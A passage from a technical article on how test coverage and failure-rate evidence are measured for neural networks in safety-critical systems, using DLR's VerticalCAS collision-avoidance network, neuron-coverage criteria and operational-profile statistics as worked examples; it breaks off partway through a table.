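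The 1.97 million rows recorded in the researchers' earlier simulations fell into only 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. Scattering the same number of rows uniformly at random over the grid would have left only about seven cells empty. After the constraints reduced the grid to 76,416 cells, the data covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%, leaving 74,415 to test. The simulations were not designed to achieve coverage, and the researchers present the case as a demonstration of the procedure.

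The constraints also removed 4,454 cells that the simulated aircraft had entered, more than two-thirds of those covered. These conditions can occur, so leaving them out is justified only if they are harmless.

### Whether the reduction loses dangerous cases

Stefani and colleagues write that their reduction discards "no safety-relevant combination". Under their assumptions, this is nearly true for the altitude limit, because the limit depends only on how fast the aircraft can move, not on any estimate of likelihood.

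Applying the limit to whole cells leaves a small gap. Counting only the cells whose centres fall within the limit gives exactly the published total of 76,416, but it leaves out 1,088 cells that the limit cuts through, each of which includes some conditions on the dangerous side. For example, an aircraft 125 feet below the intruder with 0.9 seconds left can still climb to within 77 feet of it, but the centre of its cell is beyond the limit. Keeping every cell that the limit touches would close the gap and add only those 1,088 cells.

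The assumption of a level intruder matters more. Suppose the intruder is 1,000 feet above the pilot's aircraft with 10 seconds left. The method removes this case because the separation exceeds the 633-foot limit. But if the intruder descends at 3,200 feet per minute while the pilot's aircraft climbs at the same rate, they close 1,067 feet and pass within 67 feet of each other. Stefani and colleagues explain that the two top speeds should be added when the intruder can also manoeuvre, and the limit would then reach 1,500 feet after 13 seconds. Their result holds for the encounters they simulated, but their original ODD also included climbing and descending intruders. Restoring the 32 ranges for the intruder's vertical speed would enlarge the grid from 192,000 cells to more than six million, of which the existing data cover about 0.1%.

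Merging the previous advisories raises a different problem, because the correct advice for the same positions and speeds can depend on what the pilot has already been told. The network receives the previous advisory as an input partly so that it does not tell a pilot to climb and then, a second later, to descend. A network might respond properly to a new encounter but reverse its advice dangerously in the middle of a climb. The reduced grid would not show this gap in testing, since it counts a single recorded case as coverage for all nine previous advisories. Restoring the nine values would give 687,744 cells after the constraints, with coverage between 0.29% and 2.62%, depending on how many previous advisories appear in the recorded cases.

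Removing diverging encounters is the hardest step to defend. Suppose the intruder is 300 feet above, 16 seconds remain, and the pilot's aircraft is descending at 500 feet per minute. If nothing changes, the aircraft pass 433 feet apart. But if the network wrongly advises a climb, the pilot takes four seconds to change from the descent to a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, then climbs for the remaining 12 seconds, and the aircraft pass about 33 feet apart. The encounter is harmless only if the network gives acceptable advice, which is what the tests are supposed to establish.

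The two constraints also rest on conflicting assumptions. The altitude limit keeps a case if any manoeuvre could lead to a conflict, whereas the rule on diverging aircraft assumes that the pilot's aircraft will keep moving in the same vertical direction. The altitude limit alone removes only about a fifth of the grid, leaving 152,832 cells. The rule on diverging aircraft then halves what is left, so most of the claimed reduction comes from the constraint with the weaker justification.

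Stefani and colleagues' general method allows sparser testing of less critical combinations, so developers could use wider ranges, and therefore fewer cells, for diverging encounters. If the network is small and takes numerical inputs, they could also run it directly on one example from every cell, which takes little computing time. Simulated flights take longer, but they also show what happens after the pilot follows the advice.

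The percentage also depends on the outer limits. DLR's researchers have used at least three sets of limits for this function. The ODD by Werner and colleagues allows relative altitudes up to 10,000 feet, the coverage example stops at 1,500, and the August follow-up uses 2,800. A reader cannot compare coverage figures from these papers without first putting them on the same grid.

### Single values, pairs and full combinations

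Covering each parameter separately, or each pair of parameters, requires fewer tests than covering every cell. The table compares the three criteria on the VerticalCAS grid before the constraints are applied, with 100 ranges for altitude, 32 for vertical speed and 60 for time.

| What the tests must include | Items to cover | Fewest tests | Share of the 192,000 cells reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every range of each parameter | 192 | 100 | 0.05% |
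| Every pair of ranges | 11,120 | 6,000 | 3.1% |
| Every combination of three ranges | 192,000 | 192,000 | 100% |

There are 100 × 32 + 100 × 60 + 32 × 60 = 11,120 pairs. Of these, 6,000 are pairs of altitude and time, and each test can include only one of them, so covering them all takes at least 6,000 tests. The same 6,000 tests also cover the other pairs if testers cycle through the 32 vertical speeds as they move along the altitudes and times.

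DLR's recorded data reached 6,455 cells of this grid, more than a complete pairwise set would need, but did not achieve pairwise coverage, because Stefani and colleagues' plot of altitude against time has large empty areas. The total number of covered cells is a poor measure of how the tests are spread.

Coverage can look far higher when it is measured for each parameter separately than when it is measured for combinations of parameters. The follow-up study by Stefani and colleagues examined what appear to be the same VerticalCAS simulations, one parameter at a time and with somewhat different limits. The data covered about 90% of the altitude ranges, 64% of the vertical speed ranges and all the time ranges. Coverage of combinations was 2.62%. A developer who reported only single-parameter coverage could therefore mislead a reviewer with accurate figures.

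Pairwise tests can similarly miss failures that depend on a combination of three variables. In the 6,000-test set, each pair of altitude and time appears with only one of the 32 vertical speeds. If the network fails in a single cell, the chance that the set includes that cell is 1 in 32. This is a serious limitation for collision avoidance, because the danger depends on how far apart the aircraft are, how quickly they are closing and how much time is left, all taken together.

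Pairwise coverage saves more tests when there are many parameters with few ranges each. The stop-sign detector discussed earlier had 1,728 combinations of six features, but only 183 pairs. Each test covers 15 pairs, and covering all of them takes at least 16 tests. Twenty parameters with four ranges each have more than a trillion combinations, but a few dozen tests can include every pair. Covering every combination is impossible at that size, so pairwise coverage is a realistic minimum. Developers can then add tests for every combination of the three or four parameters that interact most strongly, such as those in the collision example.

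Choosing those parameters takes expert knowledge. Stefani and colleagues describe CACTus, a 2023 framework by Diemert, Casey and Robertson that combines this kind of testing with expert judgement to produce a manageable set of scenarios. CACTus does not measure whether the scenarios occur in realistic proportions. Weissensteiner and colleagues group similar driving scenarios and test fewer from each group, but their approach does not account for interactions between parameters.

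### Hulls, densities and sampling plans

Some measures avoid dividing the ODD into cells. The simplest compares the volume of the data's convex hull with that of the ODD. On the VerticalCAS grid, eight tests at the extreme corners would produce a hull that fills the entire ODD, even with no tests in the interior. Further tests inside the hull would not change the score. The computation needed to find a hull also becomes very large as the number of parameters grows.

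Another measure is the total volume inside spheres drawn around each data point. The result depends heavily on the radius, because a large radius means treating one test as representative of a wide range of conditions, while a small one makes nearly everything look untested. In a comparison summarised by Stefani and colleagues, Hirschle and colleagues found that this measure can exceed 100%. That can happen if the volumes of overlapping spheres are added together, because two identical tests then count twice.

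Hirschle and colleagues found density estimates more promising. These add up kernels around the data points, like those in the data-driven ODD, to show where the data are dense or sparse. The method works better with many parameters and shows developers where to collect more data. But it can hide gaps narrower than the kernels themselves, and developers still have to decide how low a density is too low.

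For data with many dimensions, EASA also suggests principal component analysis, which projects the data onto a plot with two or three axes. Empty patches on the plot may reveal missing data. A full plot is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because the projection can hide a gap. If testers had tried every altitude and time in the collision example, but only while the aircraft was climbing, a plot of altitude against time would show no gap.

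Sampling plans instead spread the tests well at the start. In Latin hypercube sampling, a plan with 100 tests divides each parameter into 100 ranges and uses every range exactly once. This guarantees full coverage of each parameter on its own with very few tests. But on the VerticalCAS grid, 100 tests can include at most 100 of the 6,000 pairs of altitude and time, or 1.7%. The plan is therefore useful for estimating average behaviour, but much less useful for showing that no combination has been missed.

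Collins Aerospace tried such plans with EASA in the 2023 ForMuLA project, on a component that predicts the remaining useful life of equipment. The team proposed dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each had enough examples. Stefani and colleagues describe this as the closest earlier work to their own. The ForMuLA team demonstrated the check only on combinations of mission type and operating environment, and judged the result by looking at a plot.

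### Coverage in the wrong proportions

A data set can reach every range and still contain far too much of one condition. In their follow-up, Stefani and colleagues therefore compare the data for each parameter with a target distribution, which describes how often each value should occur. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

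Here $P(x)$ is the share of the data that should fall in range $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the share that actually does. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Stefani and colleagues call a result below 0.05 excellent and one of 0.5 or more a failure, and they stress that these thresholds are their own, not regulatory limits. For the cells of the shuttle example, the set in proportion to use scores 0, while the set with equal numbers of images scores 0.61 and fails despite having full coverage.

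EASA's guidance suggests more traditional statistical tests, including the chi-squared test, which checks whether a difference between the data and the target could be due to chance. Stefani and colleagues found it useless for their data. With nearly two million rows, even a trivial difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the test rejected every parameter. They replaced it with Cramér's V, which corrects for the number of rows to measure the size of the difference. The table shows their results for VerticalCAS and for HCAS, the network that advises pilots to turn.

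| Network and parameter | Ranges filled | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS, relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| VerticalCAS, own vertical speed | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| VerticalCAS, time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| HCAS, distance to intruder | 100% | 0.02 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| HCAS, bearing of intruder | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |
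| HCAS, relative heading | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.56 (fail) |
| HCAS, intruder's speed | 100% | 0.04 (excellent) | 0.02 (excellent) |
| HCAS, time to closest approach | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Stefani and colleagues accept a parameter only if the data fill all its ranges and it scores good or better on both measures. Four of the eight parameters pass. The measures disagree on three others, which the researchers attribute to empty ranges, because the KL divergence is very sensitive to them. An empty range would make the divergence infinite, so they assign each empty range a share of one in a million. A single empty range that should hold 1% of the data then adds about 0.09 to the divergence, enough to move a parameter from excellent to good.

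The published values of Cramér's V also look too low. By the paper's formula, a KL divergence of 0.02 for distance should correspond to a V of about 0.2, ten times the reported value. If the value for altitude is too low by a similar factor, altitude should clearly fail, and the two measures would then agree. Developers who adopt these thresholds should check the calculation first.

The targets deserve as much scrutiny as the scores because the researchers had no operational records and relied on expert assumptions. They assumed that relative altitude would follow a broad bell curve over the whole ODD, but their data are concentrated within 500 feet of zero. They concede that real encounters also concentrate at small relative altitudes, so the failing data may be more realistic than the target. The excellent score for time is unsurprising because a recorder that takes readings at a constant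 rate during a countdown will collect about the same number in every second.

The follow-up puts this check before the search for missing combinations. The researchers reason that correcting the proportions means adding data, which would invalidate any earlier check of the combinations. The opposite order would make more sense, because adding data cannot empty a cell that is already covered, while filling missing cells does change the proportions. In the collision example the change could be small, since adding one row for each of the 74,415 missing cells would enlarge the data set by only 4%. If the data came from a small set of expensive flight tests, the developers might need separate sets for checking the proportions and covering the combinations.

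### Checking the list of conditions against the data

None of these measures can detect a condition that the ODD leaves out, but research on automated driving offers a partial remedy. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that de Gelder and colleagues introduced for checking automated vehicles. Type I is the usual measure, the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover. Type II measures how much of the recorded driving fits a scenario category in the developers' catalogue.

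Suppose a catalogue has 50 categories, including overtaking and a pedestrian crossing the road, and 1,000 hours of recordings include examples of 45. Type I coverage is 90%. If 60 of the hours contain events that fit no category, such as a car reversing along a motorway, Type II coverage is 94%. The developers can use the five missing categories to decide what to record next and the 60 hours to find gaps in their catalogue. Type II coverage can miss events too rare to appear in the recordings, and it depends on how loosely the developers define each category.

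*What Did I Learn?* proposes a measure like Type I for a component that plans a car's route. It would count the training examples of each road context, such as a particular type of junction. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) announces related work with the self-driving company Wayve on a standard method, meant to work for any system, for testing driving data sets against an ODD.

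Aviation developers could borrow the Type II measure. In the follow-up's VerticalCAS data, the recorded times span about 150 seconds, while the ODD covers only the last 40 seconds before the closest approach. Many of the rows outside the ODD come from after the aircraft have passed each other, when a collision is no longer likely. Others come from earlier in the encounter, when the network may already be giving advice. The usual coverage ratio ignores all these rows. A Type II measure would count them as outside the ODD, and the developers would have to explain why the network does not need to handle them.

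## Coverage measured inside the neural network

Because people choose the parameters that define an ODD, tests can fill every cell of it and still miss a distinction that affects the network's behavior. Some researchers therefore measure coverage inside the network, by recording how much of its possible internal activity the tests have produced. They took the idea from conventional software testing, where aviation authorities require a similar measure for code.

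### Structural coverage of conventional software

Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues explain the requirement in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001). Engineers first write tests from the requirements and confirm that every requirement has one. They then run these tests and measure structural coverage, which records the parts of the code that ran. Code that serves no requirement could do something nobody intended, and tests written from requirements alone cannot rule this out.

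Aviation uses three main coverage measures, and the strictest is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose the shuttle's code contains the rule "brake if the detector reports a pedestrian or the operator presses the button".

| Measure | What the tests must do | Tests for the braking rule | Software levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | Pedestrian only | A, B and C |
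| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | Pedestrian only; neither | A and B |
| MC/DC | Also show that each condition can change the decision by itself | Pedestrian only; neither; button only | A |

If the programmer forgot the button, the tests for decision coverage would still pass, because the button isn't pressed in any of them. The third test would expose the mistake. MC/DC also needs far fewer tests than checking every combination of conditions. For a decision with 36 inputs, MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests, whereas testing every combination would take about 22 years at 100 tests per second. NASA's *SWE-219* requires 100% MC/DC for the agency's own safety-critical software.

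Hayhurst and colleagues stress that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. When the tests have not run some of the code, engineers should look for the missing requirement or test. They should not write a test from the code just to make it run, because people who work from the code tend to accept whatever it does as correct. Much of the research on neural networks goes against this advice by generating tests to raise coverage.

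### Counting neurons

Structural coverage says little about a neural network, because almost any input runs all of its code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that in most of the systems they tested, one random input did so but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting the neurons instead. A neuron is a unit that combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result, and it counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold $t$. If $N$ is the set of neurons and $T$ the set of test inputs, neuron coverage is

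$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Imagine a network with four neurons and two test images:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Second image | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first image activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 50%. The second image adds neuron 2 and raises coverage to 75%. If the developers lower the threshold to 0.25, neuron 4 also counts and coverage reaches 100%, although the tests have not changed.

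The threshold matters just as much in real networks. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues scaled each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 and measured coverage in eight networks. The original test images covered an average of 86% of neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2 and 1.2% at 0.75. At a low threshold, full coverage may mean very little. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports that networks still failed on unusual inputs after coverage reached 100%.

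### Finer measures

Later researchers proposed criteria that are harder to satisfy. *DeepGauge* (2018) records the lowest and highest output of each neuron during training, divides that range into $k$ sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach. If each neuron in the example ranges from 0 to 1 and $k$ is 4, the two images reach 7 of the 16 sections, or 44%.

*DeepGauge* also counts neuron outputs outside the range seen in training. Its neuron boundary coverage includes outputs below or above that range, and its strong neuron activation coverage includes only those above it. These measures can point testers to unusual behaviour, but they are a doubtful target for a safety case because an image that pushes many neurons beyond their training range may lie outside the ODD, where the developers make no claim about the network.

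*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapted MC/DC by treating a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. In its sign-sign coverage, two inputs cover a pair of neurons if the first neuron switches on or off from one input to the other, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second neuron also switches. Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, so it is a stricter test, but it takes more work because two neighbouring layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs.

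The comparison with MC/DC is weaker than it first appears. Unlike a condition in code, which is either true or false, a neuron that stays on can still change its output by any amount. In Sun and colleagues' worked example, a pair of inputs counts as covered because the first neuron's output falls from 0.4 to 0 and the decision neuron's total falls from 0.8 to −14. But the −14 comes entirely from another neuron in the first layer, whose output rises from 0 to 2 and is multiplied by a weight of −7. Without that rise, the total would have fallen only to 0, which does not count as a switch under the paper's definition. The pair therefore does not show that the first neuron independently affects the decision neuron, which is what MC/DC is meant to establish.

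Yuan and colleagues designed Neural Coverage (NLC), published in 2023, to avoid thresholds and sections. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that NLC does not really measure coverage, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, though the larger test set is no worse.

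Yuan and colleagues addressed this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. NLC also has no maximum, so developers can't tell from it when they have tested enough. A threshold is arbitrary, but it gives them a fixed list of items to cover.

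### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Early studies often supported a coverage measure by reporting that it helped find errors. Pei and colleagues altered images both to make similar networks give different outputs and to activate unused neurons. They found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network correctly turned left in the original image, but turned right and hit a guardrail when the image was slightly darker. These errors do not show that coverage helped, because searching for different outputs would find errors even without it.

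*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) concludes that the reported success of high-coverage testing probably came from the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, and not from the coverage. In the paper's preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space that the criteria define, while natural images were very sparse in it.

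Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the connection on a larger scale. They used six networks that classify digits or small photographs and two that steer a car. For each test set, they altered 100 images with one of two standard attack methods. They added a term that raised coverage by pushing the neurons in a layer towards equal activity, and they varied the term's strength. This produced 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images in total.

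They then asked whether the test sets with higher coverage were better in three respects: how often the altered images fooled the network, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the network's answers were spread across the classes. Each row of the table summarises 64 correlations. A correlation of at least 0.7 counts as strong.

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage | Negative correlations |
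|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fooled the network | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 | 44 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 | 21 |

The attacks succeeded 65% of the time on average without the extra term and 35% with the term at its strongest. Some of that fall is unsurprising, since an attack that must also raise coverage has less freedom to fool the network. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against generating tests to raise coverage than against using coverage to measure tests collected for other reasons. Harel-Canada and colleagues similarly warn that naively raising neuron coverage can sacrifice other qualities of a test set, but they do not call the measure useless.

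Other studies reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its result in its title. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on images from a coverage-driven tool. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), those networks did not improve in line with coverage, and the tool was less effective than an ordinary attack method.

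Most of this research, for and against, counts only adversarial examples as faults. A safety case must also cover ordinary mistakes, such as missing a pedestrian in heavy rain. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the criteria on a wider range of faults, including deliberately faulty networks that imitate developers' errors. In their small trial of 101 such networks, an ordinary test set exposed 44, and a slightly altered version that left the original network's answers unchanged exposed 46. There is still no comprehensive collection of real faults for comparing coverage measures.

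*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) still reports neuron coverage, alongside the number and variety of failures. The paper counts a failure whenever the network's answer to a modified image differs from its answer to the original, whether or not the original answer was right.

### Coverage of learned features

Another approach measures coverage in a latent space, a compressed description of the inputs, instead of over single neurons. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes two such measures, Input Distribution Coverage (IDC) and K-section Manifold Combination Coverage. Both use a variational autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reduce each training image to a short list of numbers from which it can approximately rebuild the image. Developers divide the range of each number into sections and count the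 combinations of sections that their test images reach, much as they count cells in an ODD.

The autoencoder's numbers may capture features such as brightness or shape without anyone having to name them. But because the autoencoder is separate from the network under test, these features may not be the ones that affect that network's predictions. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) instead evaluates test data using the last hidden layer of the tested network, because that layer holds the features the network uses to make its predictions.

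Some evidence suggests that latent spaces are more useful than neuron counts. Kim and colleagues report that IDC correlates strongly with fault detection. However, they also say that, to their knowledge, coverage research has evaluated few or no faults other than adversarial examples. It therefore remains unclear whether latent-space coverage predicts ordinary failures in service.

Latent coverage can also be easy to achieve. Kim and colleagues applied one method to a standard test set of 10,000 small photographs and found that the images fell into 40 clusters. By that measure, 40 images, one from each cluster, were enough to represent the diversity of the whole set. If a network misclassified 5% of the images in every cluster, a test on those 40 images would have about a 13% chance of revealing no errors.

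Like an ODD derived from recorded data, a latent space inherits the gaps in its training data. A reviewer may notice that fog is missing from an ODD written by experts, but cannot see this from a list of unnamed numbers.

### What a safety case can take from these measures

Even so, internal measures can reveal gaps that named parameters miss. Kim and colleagues point out that two images may look almost the same to a person but produce very different activity in a network, and that images that look different may produce similar activity. For example, two images from the rainy-night cell of the shuttle's grid might produce very different activity because headlights shine into the camera in one of them. If every test image in that cell is free of glare, ODD coverage is complete but the tests have missed a condition that may affect the detector. Conversely, a snowy road and a pale, dry one lie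 in different cells but might produce similar activity, so testing both might add less than one would expect from the grid.

Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that testing gives more assurance when developers combine measures that depend on the network's structure with measures that do not. Developers could do this as engineers use structural coverage of code. They would run the tests planned from the ODD, look for regions of the last hidden layer that training images reach but test images do not, and examine the training images in those regions. If many of these images show glare, the developers would add it to the ODD as a missing parameter and collect new test images to check whether the detector can cope with it.

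There are three arguments for leaving internal coverage out of a safety case. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, accepts that tests based on a network's structure can point to systematic errors, but objects that they do not establish that the system is valid for its intended use, as a safety case must. That requires tests that represent the conditions of use. Measuring internal coverage also takes a lot of work, as Byun and colleagues note, because developers retrain a network many times and have to measure each version again. Finally, a team can raise the coverage percentage by changing the threshold or the number of sections, just as it can by merging cells of an ODD.

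These objections apply mainly to the percentage. A faulty detector can have neuron coverage as high as a good one, so a high figure is weak evidence that the detector is safe. A region that the tests have not reached is more informative, because it gives developers a specific doubt to investigate. The effort is easier to justify for a network that processes camera images than for VerticalCAS, whose inputs the ODD already lists.

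## From tested conditions to a failure rate

Safety requirements usually limit how often a component may fail, for example to one missed pedestrian in 100. A coverage figure describes which conditions the tests have reached, so developers cannot compare it directly with such a limit. To estimate a failure rate, they also need to run enough tests in each condition and know how often each condition occurs in use.

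### What one passed test proves

In DLR's method, a single test covers a cell. A network that fails on 95% of the inputs in that cell would still pass one randomly chosen test 5% of the time. With 95% confidence, a pass therefore rules out only failure rates above 0.95 in that cell.

If $n$ independent random tests all pass, the upper limit is the failure rate $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

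*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) uses the same reasoning for a tool that turns plain language into engineering models. The tool succeeded in all 604 trials, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 0.5%. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, developers set $p$ to 0.001 and solve for $n$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

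If each of the 76,416 cells that DLR's method leaves in the VerticalCAS grid needs 2,995 tests without a failure, the total is about 229 million tests. That is feasible for a small network with numerical inputs, because a computer that runs and checks 100,000 inputs a second would finish in under 40 minutes. If each test were a simulated encounter that took one second to run, the tests would take more than seven years.

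Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. If the true failure rate in every cell were just above 1 in 1,000, about 3,800 cells would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all the cells at once, the developers would need about 14,200 tests in each, or 1.1 billion in total.

The average failure rate over all the cells is much easier to establish. If the system passes one random test in each of the 76,416 cells, the upper limit on that average is about 1 in 25,000, although the limit for any single cell is still 0.95. But this average gives every cell the same weight. If one cell accounts for a tenth of real encounters, the overall failure rate could be up to 9.5%, because that cell has been tested only once.

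### Drawing tests from actual use

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the conditions that a system meets in use. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a model's failure probability over the distribution of its inputs, and calls a careful description of that distribution a key requirement when defining the ODD. If developers draw 2,995 tests at random from the profile and none fails, they can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, regardless of the number of cells. On the VerticalCAS grid, these tests would reach at most 3.9% of the cells, so developers can have strong evidence about the overall rate even when coverage is very low.

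The cells that the tests miss may be dangerous. Suppose one encounter in 100,000 falls in a cell where the network always fails. There is a 97% chance that none of the 2,995 tests will reach that cell. The claim about the overall failure rate would still be true, because the cell adds only 0.00001 to the rate. But if each of these failures leads to a collision, one in 100,000 encounters is far too many. The profile can also change, and if a new flight route makes the cell 200 times as common, the cell alone will cause a failure in 1 in 500 encounters.

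The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 2,995 frames in about 100 seconds, but they may all show the same street in the same light. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a monitor that decides whether to intervene in an automated car's driving. They point out that the monitor's successive decisions may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation.

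The records also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two unnecessary interventions and two missed ones. If the log records only the total of four failures, an assessor cannot tell how many were missed interventions. Salako and Muhammad found that such incomplete records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

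Failed tests also need careful interpretation. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) stresses that one failure shows only that failure is possible, and that an estimated rate means little without its uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 0.001 and the measured rate is 0.003. With 3 failures in 1,000 tests, the component may well be acceptable, since one with a true rate of 0.001 would fail at least 3 times in about 8% of such trials. With 30 failures in 10,000 tests, luck is a very unlikely explanation, since a component with a true rate of 0.001 would fail that often in fewer than one in a million such trials.

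### How the mix of tests changes the score

Wiesbrock uses an imaginary classifier to show why proportions matter. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its developer has promised a customer 90% accuracy in Germany. Two testers each choose 1,000 images.

| Test set | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Proportions in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

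Both testers cover both animals and measure correctly, but one would accept the classifier and the other would reject it. The 90.7% figure also rests on the assumption that dogs and cats appear in the images in the same ratio as in the population. A street camera would probably capture a higher proportion of dogs, because people walk them. If nine out of ten animals in its images were dogs, the correct figure would be 86%. The profile therefore has to describe the inputs that reach the sensor rather than the population.

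Testers can correct a poor mix afterwards by weighting the result for each animal by its real share:

$$\tfrac{3}{7} \times 85\% + \tfrac{4}{7} \times 95\% \approx 90.7\%$$

The correction makes the result less certain. The first tester has only 100 images of dogs, so the weighted accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 1,000 images chosen at random. Wiesbrock therefore advises testers to recalculate the statistical significance after weighting. The correction also requires full coverage, because a test set without dogs gives no result for dogs to weight.

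### Wiesbrock's probability-weighted ontologies

A real ODD has far more than two classes. Wiesbrock proposes describing it with a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON), which lists the objects and conditions that can occur, divides them into classes, and gives each class a probability. "Ontology" here means the whole description, not only the relations between parameters.

Nobody could specify a probability for every combination, so developers specify how common each value is on its own and describe the dependencies in simple terms. In Wiesbrock's railway example, they enter the shares of urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines, and state that curves tend to become gentler in that order. An algorithm calculates the joint probabilities, from which the developers can draw random test cases, such as a track with five sections that starts with a short left-hand curve. For each section,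 a program picks an exact length and radius from the chosen ranges, and the resulting track can go into a simulator.

Wiesbrock also advises developers to keep splitting a class until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout it. If black dogs are harder to recognise than others, they need their own class. If a third of dogs are black, this class has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3, or 1/7. The stop-sign detector's "high" fog level would break this rule, since the detector worked in two-thirds of that range and failed in the rest. Wiesbrock admits that developers can hardly follow the rule systematically, and recommends that they make the model as fine as they can.

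Once the tests follow the profile, statistics can determine how many are enough. The simplest stopping rule, 2,995 tests without a failure, rejects many good components. A detector that fails once in 2,000 inputs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. One of Wiesbrock's rules limits two errors instead: rejecting a component whose failure rate is $p$, as the developers expect, and accepting one whose rate is at the limit $p_0$. If the permitted chances of these errors are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the number of tests is

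$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma + z_\beta\,\sigma_0}{p_0-p}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $\sigma_0=\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}$ are the standard deviations of a single test result at the two failure rates. For a 5% chance of error, $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ each equal 1.645, a value taken from the normal distribution. With $p$ at 0.0005, $p_0$ at 0.001 and both error probabilities at 5%, the developers need about 31,500 tests, more than ten times as many as under the simple rule. They have to fix this number in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good is more likely to pass a bad component.

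An acceptable overall rate can hide a serious failure. Wiesbrock describes a detector that may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people. If both groups are equally common, the average roughly meets the limit, although dark-skinned people are 200 times as likely to go undetected. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately. Even if no test fails, that takes almost 300 million tests per group, so testing alone is unlikely to support such a strict limit.

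In earlier experiments, Wiesbrock found that even rough probability models gave significantly better results than combinatorial test sets. The railway model is still a sketch. Several of its probabilities are simple assumptions, such as that each number of track sections from three to seven is equally likely. A detailed trial on a particular AI system is planned next. If the assumed probabilities are wrong, the calculated failure rate will be wrong too, however many tests the developers run.

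### Adding up the cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine the operational profile with the failure rate in each cell:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here $\lambda$ is the overall failure probability, $m$ is the number of cells, $Op_i$ is the chance that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the failure rate inside that cell. Full coverage means only that developers have at least one test for estimating each $\lambda_i$.

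Suppose the shuttle's ODD has three cells, and the detector may miss at most 1% of pedestrians.

| Cell | Share of use | Failure rate in the cell | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 80% | 0.2% | 0.16% |
| Night, dry | 15% | 1% | 0.15% |
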